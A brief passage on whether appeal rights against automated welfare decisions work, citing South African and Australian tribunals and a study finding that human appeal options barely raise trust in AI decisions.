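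An appeal is a real second decision only if someone can consider new evidence and change the result. The tribunals for South Africa's grant and Australia's disability plan each fall short on one of these. Even a good appeal may not win much public support. According to idw, trust in the AI rose only slightly when Dong and colleagues told some participants that they could appeal to a human official. The appeal would still be worth having for people the model had wrongly turned away.
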